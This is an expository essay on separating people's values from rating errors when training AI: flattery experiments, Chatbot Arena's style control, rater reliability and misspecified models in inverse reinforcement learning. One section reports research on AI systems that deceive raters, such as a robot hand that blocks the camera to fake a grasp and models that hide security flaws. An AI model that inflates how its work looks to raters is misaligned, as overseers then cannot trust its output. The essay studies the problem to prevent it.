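This reply makes the proposal less ambitious. A model with gaps can't guide an AI in every situation, and the gaps are likely to be largest in decisions about whole lives and societies, where people would most like an AI to improve on their judgement. The gaps are also easy to miss. If designers ask the woman to rate both countries out of ten, she will probably give two numbers, and unless the model allows for the possibility that she has no preference, any difference between the numbers will be counted as a preference.

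## Collecting ratings and estimating the parameters

Once designers have a model and have decided which of its parameters count as errors, they need ratings that let them separate the errors from the values. Existing ratings often don't allow this. For example, the strong essays in the teacher's pile were mostly neat, so a simple fit attributed part of the bonus for handwriting to the argument. Designers can avoid this problem by controlling what the raters see.

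### An experiment on wording

Suppose an AI proposes two plans for a town, X and Y, and residents rate each plan from 0 to 10. The designers suspect residents rate a plan higher when its description flatters them. To measure the effect, they write two descriptions of each plan, one plain and one that compliments the reader, and make sure both promise the same things. They decide at random who reads which description, so that generous raters don't all end up with the flattering one. Nobody reads both descriptions of the same plan, because anyone who did could guess the purpose and adjust their ratings.

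The average ratings are:

| | Plain wording | Flattering wording |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Plan Y | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The designers fit the model

rating = v + e × flattery + noise

where flattery is 1 or 0 and each plan has its own v. The fit gives a value of 5.0 for X, 6.0 for Y and an e of 1.5. Resetting e to zero leaves 5.0 and 6.0 as the corrected ratings.

These estimates come from noisy ratings, so they have a margin of error. Suppose each of the four cells contains 50 ratings with a standard deviation of 2. The wording estimate averages two differences, one for each plan, and so depends on all four cells. Its standard error, roughly how far it tends to fall from the figure that unlimited ratings would give, is

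½ × √(4 × 2² / 50) = 0.28

The designers can therefore be fairly confident that flattery adds between 0.95 and 2.05 points. Four times as many ratings would halve this uncertainty.

The experiment also tests the model's assumption that flattery adds the same amount to every plan. Here it adds exactly 1.5 to both. But the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 0.57, so if flattery added a point more to one plan than to the other, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. The assumption must fail near the top of the scale, where a plan worth 9.5 can't gain another 1.5.

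To measure noise, the designers ask some residents to rate the same description again a few weeks later, much as the neuroeconomists did with supermarket products. Suppose the differences between the two ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The noise in each rating then has a standard deviation of 2/√2, or about 1.4, and accounts for half of the variance within a cell. The other half is lasting disagreement between residents. Asking the same residents again would reduce the noise but not the disagreement, some of which may come from their different values.

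The correction is right only if flattery is no part of what people value in a plan. Some residents may take the compliments as a sign that the planners will treat them with respect, and for them the 1.5 belongs in v. The experiment would measure the same effect in either case, so the designers still need one of the standards from the previous section to decide whether to remove it. They also treat plain wording as neutral when they reset e to zero, although a plain description might strike people as curt and lower their ratings. That would change the corrected scores but not the ranking, since Y leads by a point in either wording.

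### Ratings without the experiment

Suppose the residents had rated only the flattering description of X and the plain description of Y. The averages would be 6.5 and 6.0, so X would win without a correction. If the designers somehow knew that flattery adds 1.5, they would lower X's average to 5.0 and Y would win.

However, these ratings can't show that the wording effect is 1.5, because they show only that X's value and the effect add up to 6.5. A value of 6.5 with no effect fits the ratings exactly, as does a value of 5.0 with an effect of 1.5. The plans tie at an effect of 0.5, and a larger effect reverses their ranking. Statisticians call a parameter *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would fix it to one value. The wording effect is not identifiable here, because more ratings would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

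Bayesian inference will produce an answer anyway, because it starts from the designers' prior beliefs. Suppose they have no prior opinion about the plans but expect flattery to add about 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They will then give Y an 84% chance of being the better plan, since that is the chance that flattery adds more than 0.5 points. The figure will still be 84% after a million ratings, because it comes entirely from their prior about flattery. Relying on that prior may be acceptable if it comes from experiments on similar plans, but then the designers are assuming that flattery works the same way here.

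Unlike the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, this one disappears once the designers collect the two missing cells.

### Writing the likelihood

Four tidy averages need no special method, but real ratings are uneven. Some plans have hundreds of ratings and others three, and several suspected biases operate together. Designers then estimate everything at once from the *likelihood*, the probability that the model gives to the recorded ratings for a particular setting of its parameters. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a single rating r contributes

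(1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−(r − v − e × flattery)² / (2σ²))

where exp(x) is the exponential function. With independent noise, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. *Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the settings of v, e and σ that make the product largest. For v and e, this amounts to making the squared gaps between the ratings and the model's predictions as small as possible in total, and in the example it gives exactly 5.0, 6.0 and 1.5.

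Bayesian inference combines the same likelihood with the designers' prior. The two methods nearly agree with 200 well-balanced ratings and a mild prior, but they can differ a lot when there are few ratings per parameter.

If people compare plans instead of rating them, the designers can add the error term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B + e × (flattery of A − flattery of B))))

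Each recorded choice contributes this probability to the likelihood if the person chose A, or one minus it if they chose B. With e set to zero, the fitted model predicts what people would choose if both descriptions were equally flattering.

### Raters who differ

The model so far gives everyone the same e, although some people are more susceptible to flattery than others. Designers could estimate a separate e for each rater from that rater's ratings alone, but most raters supply too few. They could also ignore the differences, and would then correct a vain rater too little and an indifferent one too much. The usual compromise is a *hierarchical model*, which gives each rater their own parameter but assumes that all these parameters come from a common distribution:

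e for rater i = average e + individual deviation

The deviations have a standard deviation τ, which the designers estimate along with the other parameters. They use the whole group's ratings to estimate what a typical rater is like, and each rater's own ratings to estimate how far that rater differs from the typical one.

Suppose the average e is 1.5 and τ is 0.5. One resident has rated eight plans in plain wording and eight others in flattering wording. After allowance for the plans' values, her flattering ratings are 4.0 points higher. With noise of standard deviation 2, that figure has a standard error of 1, so it is much less reliable than the group's. The model weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty:

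(4.0/1² + 1.5/0.5²) / (1/1² + 1/0.5²) = 2.0

Her estimated e is 2.0, much closer to the group's average than to her raw figure. If she had rated 32 plans in each wording, the estimate would rise to 2.75. The values can vary between raters in the same way, so that a rater who likes parks more than her neighbours doesn't count as biased.

Differences between raters also make the estimated average effect less certain. Suppose only ten residents supply all 200 ratings, and their susceptibility varies with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average effect rises from 0.28 to √(0.08 + 1/10), or about 0.42. More ratings from the same ten people could not bring it below about 0.32. To estimate the average across residents in general more precisely than that, the designers would need ratings from more residents.

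### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The largest public use of such a correction is on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site ranks chatbots by their Bradley–Terry scores. Its operators suspected that visitors reward long, heavily formatted answers regardless of their content, and in August 2024 they added a correction called *style control*.

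LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. Besides a score for each chatbot, the model has a coefficient for the difference in length between the two answers and one each for the differences in headers, bold text and lists. It measures length as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and then puts the result on a common scale with the other features. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that chatbots process. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02 while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The fit estimates the chatbots' scores and the style coefficients together from the votes, and the corrected ranking uses only the scores.

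Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two chatbots are equally strong and their answers equally formatted, the one whose answer is longer by one unit on the common scale should win about 56% of the votes. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the model, however, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with many lists are presumably also long, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length. Leaving any bias out of the model can similarly distort designers' estimates of the other biases and of the values.

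Several chatbots moved a long way in the overall ranking:

| Chatbot | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

All these chatbots are now old, but the size of the changes shows how much a modest bias can matter when the competitors are closely matched.

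Style control doesn't hold content fixed, which is the main safeguard of the wording experiment. The chatbots determine the length of their answers, and a longer answer may be better because it's longer. For example, LMSYS notes that writing out the steps of a reasoning problem lengthens an answer and may also improve it. If it does, the model attributes some of that improvement to length and removes it from the score. LMSYS acknowledged this limitation and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

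### Length, information and tone

A related correction applies to AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of a fixed baseline and tends to prefer longer ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression to the judge's preferences, with the length difference as one input, then predicts what the judge would have preferred if that difference had been zero. This is the same operation as resetting e. It raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's results and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is hard to interpret because Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control and its visitors' votes had their own length bias, so the judge may have moved closer to votes that were still wrong.

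Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found in controlled experiments that such judges favour longer answers because they contain more information. They correct for length by comparing answers of similar length rather than by using a regression. Their finding raises a problem for both kinds of correction. If people want the extra information, part of the length effect reflects something they value, and setting the whole coefficient to zero penalises a chatbot for telling them more. Designers could try to separate padding from information by testing three versions of an answer: the original, one with added facts, and one with the same number of extra words but no new information. Comparing the padded version with the original would show how much length alone affects the rating.

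The same term could go into the reward model used in RLHF. During training, the reward model would predict people's choices from a score for each answer plus a separate length term. The designers would then drop the length term before using the scores to train a chatbot. This works only if the network can't also learn to reward length from the text, the same difficulty that arose with the teacher's handwriting. A reward model also needs a more reliable correction than a leaderboard does, because training will adapt the chatbot to any error left in the scores.

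Tone is harder still to classify as an error. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended style control to emoji and to the tone of the answers, which a language model sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of tone, since it may partly reflect which chatbots tend to be cheerful. In the fitted model, all the tone coefficients were far smaller than the one for length. With style and tone both controlled, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Even with these controls, the study was observational.

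Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is likely because some visitors asked for insults, with prompts like "Roast me". Those visitors wanted a harsh tone, so a polite answer was worse. A single coefficient for each tone can't represent this. The designers would need coefficients that depend on the prompt, and they would have to decide for which kinds of prompt the tone is part of the task.

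### Style control since 2024

Arena, the company that now runs the site, still uses the method. Its *FAQ* gives the ease of adding such features as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so readers who think style should count can use the uncorrected version. *Chatbot Arena*, a page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default.

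Arena has also found that an error term estimated from ratings on one task may not correct ratings on another. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affects votes about search results differently from votes about ordinary chat. In August 2025 Arena therefore made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied those effects.

In May 2026 Arena corrected for two further biases by giving each its own term in the model. It had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-chatbot conversations into comparisons between two randomly chosen chatbots. In these comparisons, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The preference for the left side is clearly an error, because an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality. The preference for chatbots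 from the same company is less clearly an error. Visitors might like the consistent style, or a chatbot might really be better at continuing a conversation begun by another chatbot from the same company.

Other companies make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Whether the influence of loading time on ratings counts as an error depends on what the ranking is for. People may reasonably prefer a fast chatbot, but a ranking meant to compare the quality of answers should leave speed out.

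### How reliable each kind of feedback is

Style control estimates biases with a known direction. Designers can also estimate how reliable people are in general, which may depend on how people give feedback. Someone may be very good at picking the better of two robot routes but bad at steering the robot with an awkward joystick. In the Boltzmann model, the parameter β measures this reliability, and designers often just set it to 1.

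Choices alone can't determine β, because the model depends only on β multiplied by the person's utilities. Someone with a β of 1 who chooses between options 2 points apart behaves exactly like someone with a β of 2 whose options are 1 point apart. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues solve this problem with a calibration phase in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They tell people what to aim for, observe their feedback, and find the β that makes that feedback most likely. Suppose people compare 100 pairs, each with one option that is 1 point better under the goal they were given. If they pick the better option 88 times, the estimate of β is ln(88/12), or about 2, and if they pick it 60 times, the estimate is about 0.4.

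Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops in small grid worlds. Each test used five pieces of feedback for each of four known goals to estimate β, and five more to infer an unknown goal. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the estimated β led to much better inferences than a fixed β of 1, and did about as well as the true β.

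Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option 2 points worse than the best one. Under her true values, the model gives this choice a probability of at most exp(−2β). This limit is 0.37 when β is 0.5, so the slip is not unusual. When β is 5, the limit is about 0.00005, so a single slip makes her true values look almost impossible and the fit moves to values that would justify the slip. If β is too low, the fit is just less certain than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that when a person never errs, her true values remain among the best-fitting ones whatever β the designers choose. This guarantee is weak when β is zero, because every set of values then fits equally well, but it supports their advice to guess low when in doubt.

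They then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for people who were short-sighted and for people who paid too much attention to the most intense moments of an experience. It made no difference for people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Fitting β often did much worse than using a method that knew the exact bias. In some of the failures, every candidate reward explained the biased behaviour about equally well, so it was impossible to tell from the behaviour which one was true.

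Lowering β therefore can't remove a bias that points in one direction, though it does make an AI more cautious about each piece of feedback, which is valuable when there is little feedback. For example, the reward model that scored confident answers 0.4 too high would score them 0.8 too high with a β of 0.5 instead of 1. All the other differences between answers would also double, so confident wording would have the same relative influence on the scores. Designers need a separate term like e to remove the bias.

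Reliability also affects which feedback is worth collecting. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people are quite rational. A person giving a demonstration can choose any possible route, and an unreliable person will often choose an uninformative one. A well-chosen comparison offers only two options, and the AI can learn from either choice. In their study with real people, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved the inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the participants got nearly right anyway. It helped most when the program could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Seven people are too few to establish how large the benefit is.

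The calibration phase can be adapted to ratings. Designers could give the teacher a set of essays and a strict marking scheme that awards points only for the argument, then measure how far her marks depart from it. Any extra marks for neatness would count as errors. But people may err differently when they apply someone else's standard than when they judge by their own, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β without assigning people an artificial goal.

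### What annotators know

Reliability also varies by person and by question. A doctor can tell which of two medical answers is correct, but a layperson may go by how well each one reads. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model in RLHF to account for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, this adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

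An adjustment of this kind can reverse a result. Suppose three laypeople prefer a fluent but wrong medical answer and one doctor prefers the correct one. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model weights all four votes equally and scores the wrong answer 1.1 higher. Now suppose the model multiplies the difference in scores by a reliability of 1 for the doctor and 0.1 for each layperson. The model then treats each layperson's choice as nearly random, so the three lay votes provide little evidence about which answer is better, and the best fit scores the correct answer about 1.6 higher.

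The result depends on the reliabilities, which the designers have to estimate or assume. They could test annotators on questions with known answers, if reliability on those questions carries over to the others. Moral questions have no answer key, so calling one rater more reliable than another is a normative assumption. The criticism in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* also applies to using a single reliability for a person and question, since this discounts a layperson's response even when that response avoided the mistake.

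Since September 2025, Arena has tried to exclude people who vote arbitrarily by filtering out votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which amounts to giving these users a reliability of zero. This seems sensible for a leaderboard, but designers who want to learn human values should be careful with such filters, because a person with rare but sincere values can also look anomalous.

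### People whose choices don't change

Every correction for wording or style needs a neutral setting to reset to, such as plain wording or equal length. Sometimes no setting is obviously neutral. For example, a company can leave employees out of a pension plan unless they ask to join, or enrol them unless they ask to leave. Many people stay with whichever arrangement the company picks, so their choices don't show what they want.

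Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from the people who would choose the same option under either default. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of employees join a company plan when they have to ask, and 85% of a similar group stay in when the company enrols them. If a default only ever moves people towards the default option, 50% would be in the plan either way, 15% would be out either way, and the remaining 35% follow the default. Among the 65% who choose consistently, 50/65, or about 77%, want the plan. This calculation doesn't require observing the same employee under both defaults, as long as the two groups are alike.

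The calculation doesn't show what the default-followers want. The share of all employees who want the plan could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the default-followers want it, to 85%, if all of them do. Goldin and Reck call this *partial identification*, because the data only narrow the answer to a range. Stronger assumptions reduce the range to a single figure. For example, if the default-followers have the same preferences as the consistent employees, 77% of all employees want the plan.

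That assumption may well be wrong, since people who follow defaults could also want different things from people who don't. Goldin and Reck therefore develop ways to study how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to presentation, and apply them to data on automatic enrolment. Suppose half the employees are over 40. In this group 80% choose consistently, and 90% of those want the plan. Among younger employees only 50% choose consistently, and 56% of those want it. Across both groups, 77% of consistent choosers want the plan, but this figure gives too much weight to the older employees, because more of them are consistent. Weighting the two age groups equally gives 73%. This still assumes that within each age group, employees who follow the default want the plan as often as those who choose consistently.

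The same approach would work for the two plans. The designers could ask some residents to choose between a flattering description of X and a plain description of Y, and others to choose between a plain description of X and a flattering description of Y. They could then estimate how many residents prefer Y whichever description is flattering. They wouldn't have to decide that plain wording is neutral, but they would still be assuming that wording shouldn't affect the choice. Residents who choose consistently may also share some other bias unrelated to wording, such as a fear of anything new. And some of those who follow the wording may have no preference between the plans, but the method would assign them one anyway.

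## Testing the corrected model

The usual way to test a model is to fit it to some of the data and check how well it predicts the rest. For a model of human ratings, this shows whether the designers have captured how people rate. It doesn't show whether they have split the ratings correctly into values and errors, because nobody has ratings from an unbiased judge to compare with the corrected model. For example, the ratings from residents who saw only one description of each town plan fit flattery effects of zero and 1.5 equally well, although the two effects favour different plans.

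### Good predictions from wrong values

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans explain how a model can predict people's behavior well and still be badly wrong about what they want. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but only if the rest of it is accurate. If it wrongly predicts that the person will rest on two of the days, it gets 98 right and scores lower than the first model. An AI that relied on the first model would give the person more boring tasks.

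The data that companies hold make this worse, because they include far more short snapshots of many people than long records of any one person. Even the long records leave out most of what happens offline. A website might log a student reading course notes every evening but have no record of the exam.

One objection is that real behaviour contains more clues than this. A student with an exam coming will concentrate on whatever the exam covers, so a model that includes the exam should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but point out that models of an underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted less accurately than models without one. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet for years the programs that best predicted the next word used only the preceding words, without the trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to predictions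 closely tied to the person's goals, such as what happens on day 100. This would help, although designers need some idea of the goal before they can tell which days matter.

Missing information causes similar mistakes. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the model assumes she knew the opening hours, it will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug widely known not to work. He may believe it works, he may have picked up the wrong bottle, or he may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If a person keeps forgetting her password and resetting it, the model might infer that she enjoys resetting passwords.

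Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. A writer has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. They fitted one model that assumes she is rational apart from random slips, and another that allows for hyperbolic discounting. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting the first model gave a very high probability to her not caring about it. That hypothesis predicted every day correctly until the ninth, when she wrote the paper. The model then treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned almost to where it had started. The model with discounting never gave a high probability to her not caring.

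### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human judgement will be exactly right, so designers need to know how quickly the inferred values get worse as the model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for inverse reinforcement learning. They measure the error in a model of a person by the *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities:

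D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, q(a) is the probability the model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all actions. D is zero if p and q are equal for every action. If a person picks the more confident of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, D is about 0.02.

Hong and colleagues first consider a person who can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any setting on a dial. For any assumed model and any set of recorded choices, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose true values differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

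The construction relies on a quirk in one person's behaviour. Suppose people who like high settings usually turn the dial up, and people who like low settings usually turn it down. One person likes low settings but is also strongly drawn to a precise point near the top, say 0.8317. This attraction covers such a narrow range that it hardly changes her overall behaviour, so D stays tiny. But if the only recorded choice is 0.8317, the model infers that she likes high settings. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded choices.

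Their second result is more encouraging. It requires the probabilities to be *strongly log-concave* in the values. Roughly, this means that if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more attractive again. In that case

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × average D

where c measures how sharply the data distinguish one set of values from another, and the average covers the situations that the person actually encounters. A model with half the divergence then has half the maximum squared error.

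Under this condition the damage is proportionate, but it can still be large. For example, the choices of raters who like confident wording differ from the model's by a D of only 0.02. Since c is about 0.2 for score differences of this size, the bound allows an error of up to √(2/0.2 × 0.02), or about 0.45. The actual error is 0.41, which is the full effect of confident wording on the score.

Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for particular biases, but these can be very loose. For short-sightedness, the bound on D depends on the difference between the person's discount factor and the one in the model. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound is 50, which guarantees almost nothing.

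The experiments are more informative. In small grid worlds, simulated people tried to reach a goal without falling into lava, and could settle for a smaller reward on the way. At each step, they had a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Some underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. Hong and colleagues gradually increased each bias and inferred the goal's value with a model that assumed no bias. The error in the inferred value grew steadily with D. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a video game where they inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to play.

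Ten people played a version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. They then moved their model in stages from near-perfect play towards this program, and the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This test is favourable because every stage moved the model directly towards the correct model of the human. Designers who add a bias to a real model don't know whether they are moving it closer to the truth, and they have much more to infer than one position.

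### Why stricter measures give worse results

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard. An inferred reward function passes only if it leads to the same best behaviour as the true one or, in a still stricter version, ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They work out exactly which departures from the usual models of behaviour still let the inferred reward function pass. Because this standard doesn't distinguish trivial mistakes from disastrous ones, their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how far apart two reward functions are.

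Hong and colleagues measure a model's error by the squared difference between the learned values and the true ones, but Skalse and Abate show why this measure can mislead. Suppose Maria values tea at 1 and coffee at 0. A model that gives tea 100 and coffee 0 has a large error but would always serve her the right drink. If she instead values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0, a model that gives tea −0.01 and coffee 0 has a tiny error but would always serve her the wrong drink.

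Their preferred measure first removes differences that never affect the ranking of behaviour, such as a constant added to every reward. It then scales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rank all behaviour alike and 1 if they rank it in opposite orders. Suppose a person choosing one drink values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0. A model that swaps the values of tea and coffee is 0.5 away from the truth.

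With this measure, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild mistakes in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the rewards that inverse reinforcement learning infers. They examine small changes in the observed behaviour as well as wrong parameters, such as a wrong discount rate. A simple calculation shows how a wrong discount rate can cause a large error. Suppose a person discounts by a factor of 0.95 a day and is just willing to give up 1 unit of value now for a reward in 50 days. The reward must be worth 1/0.95⁵⁰, or about 13 units, to her. A model with a factor of 0.99 infers a value of about 1.7 units.

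The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues' favourable bound applies to the average error, given the person's actual values and the situations she meets, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds whatever the person's true values are. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of values fits the data best, which is often false, and that the log-concavity condition holds. They found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

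Hong and colleagues give good reason to expect that better models of human error will usually lead to better estimates of values, but Skalse and Abate show that this isn't guaranteed. The lack of a guarantee matters more when an AI searches hard for options that score highly on the estimates, because it is likely to find options whose scores are wrongly high.

### Raters with false beliefs about the AI

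The theory so far assumes that people know what they are choosing or rating, but people who rate an AI often don't. In one early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the raters approved. A model that attributes their approval to what the hand actually did will infer that they want the hand to stop in front of the ball.

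In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed raters who see only part of what happened. Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for this limitation, so an AI trained with it may learn to make its work look better than it is (*deceptive inflation*). It may also waste effort showing the raters how well it has done (*overjustification*). If designers know what the raters believe happened, they can treat each rating as a judgement of those believed events instead of the real ones. In this early version, a belief is a probability for every possible sequence of events, given what the rater saw. People don't form beliefs in such detail, and designers couldn't write them all down.

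Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features instead, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature has a reward, positive or negative, and the model consists of two sums over the features:

true value = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (its reward)

rating = Σ (strength the rater believes it has) × (its reward)

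The designers must know which features the rater cares about, how strongly each is present, and how strongly she believes it is present, which leaves only the rewards unknown.

In one of their examples, a rater misses a security flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that valid code is worth 3 to her and a security flaw is worth −10. She sees valid code with a hidden flaw and rates it 3. If she never notices a flaw, the reward for flaws doesn't affect her ratings, so a reward of +10 fits them as well as −10. An AI could then learn to add flaws. But if the designers also show her valid code with an obvious flaw, she rates it −7, so the reward for a flaw must be −10. They can now correct her first rating from 3 to −7, although she still hasn't found the hidden flaw.

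Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings leave no such ambiguity about the true values. This is guaranteed if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes she has seen. Raters can therefore miss a kind of problem many times, as long as they sometimes recognise it and the designers know when they do.

Designers will rarely know a rater's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. If a complete model covers the rater's real one, designers can use it to infer the right values without knowing the real one.

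They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater watches from below, so she can't see which row either of them is in. She wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care which way round the grid is. The designers don't know how she thinks about the grid, so their model treats every arrangement separately, but it gives the same reward to arrangements that are rotations or mirror images of one another. It also assumes that only pressing can earn a reward. This model covers hers and is complete. If the designers drop the rule about mirror images, the model can reward a press in one row and penalise the same press in the other. The rater sees no difference, so her ratings can't rule this out.

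For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose a method they haven't tested, which takes the features from the internal representations of a large neural network. The network would process the full record of what happened, and a second version would represent the rater's understanding. The second version might see only what the rater saw, be told to think like a typical human evaluator, or be an earlier and less capable copy of the network. Designers would fit rewards to the ratings using the second version's features, then apply those rewards to the first version's features. Lang and Forré call the idea of instructing the network speculative, because a network can imitate a person's answers while still representing the truth internally.

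A rater can also see everything the AI did and still misjudge how well it will perform later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If raters prefer the short road because they assume the car will drive perfectly, a car that learns from them but drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

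They prove a limit on the damage for a simplified case with one-step comparisons, no random mistakes by raters, and an AI that learns to follow every stated preference:

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

The best achievable return is the highest that training could produce from the same comparisons. δ is the largest gap between how good the rater thinks an action is and the estimate that would have led to that return, and γ is the discount factor. A gap of 1 can lower the return by up to 10 when γ is 0.9, and by up to 100 when γ is 0.99.

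In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and sometimes acted at random. When comparing routes, the simulated rater assumed that the agent acted at random at a particular rate. The table shows the average return after training.

| Rate the rater assumed | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
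| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four true rates. At a true rate of 0.1, however, assuming perfect behaviour worked better, and a smaller misjudgement didn't always do less harm than a larger one.

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real people. Participants watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, watched it drift across lanes and crash, or saw no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video. The analysis covers 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they felt extremely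 confident about. This is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an AI's ability can influence preferences, but not that the influence is usually strong. To correct for it, designers would need to know how well raters expect the AI to perform and how well it will perform after training, which they can't know for certain when they collect the ratings.

### What selection does to the remaining error

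The corrected model will still contain some error. When an AI uses the model to pick the best option, an option is more likely to rank first if the model overrates it. If the AI instead only scored randomly chosen options, overestimates and underestimates would mostly cancel out.

Suppose an AI chooses among 1,000 options whose true values V have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model scores each option as V plus a leftover error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top option scores about 3.6.

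True value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores, so an option's true value is on average 80% of its score. The top-scoring option is therefore worth about 2.9. The model overrates it by about 0.7, even though its errors average zero over all the options. The choice is still a good one, since the best option available is worth only about 3.2 and a random one is worth 0 on average. Choosing from more options also still helps. Among a million, the top-scoring option scores about 5.4 and is worth about 4.3.

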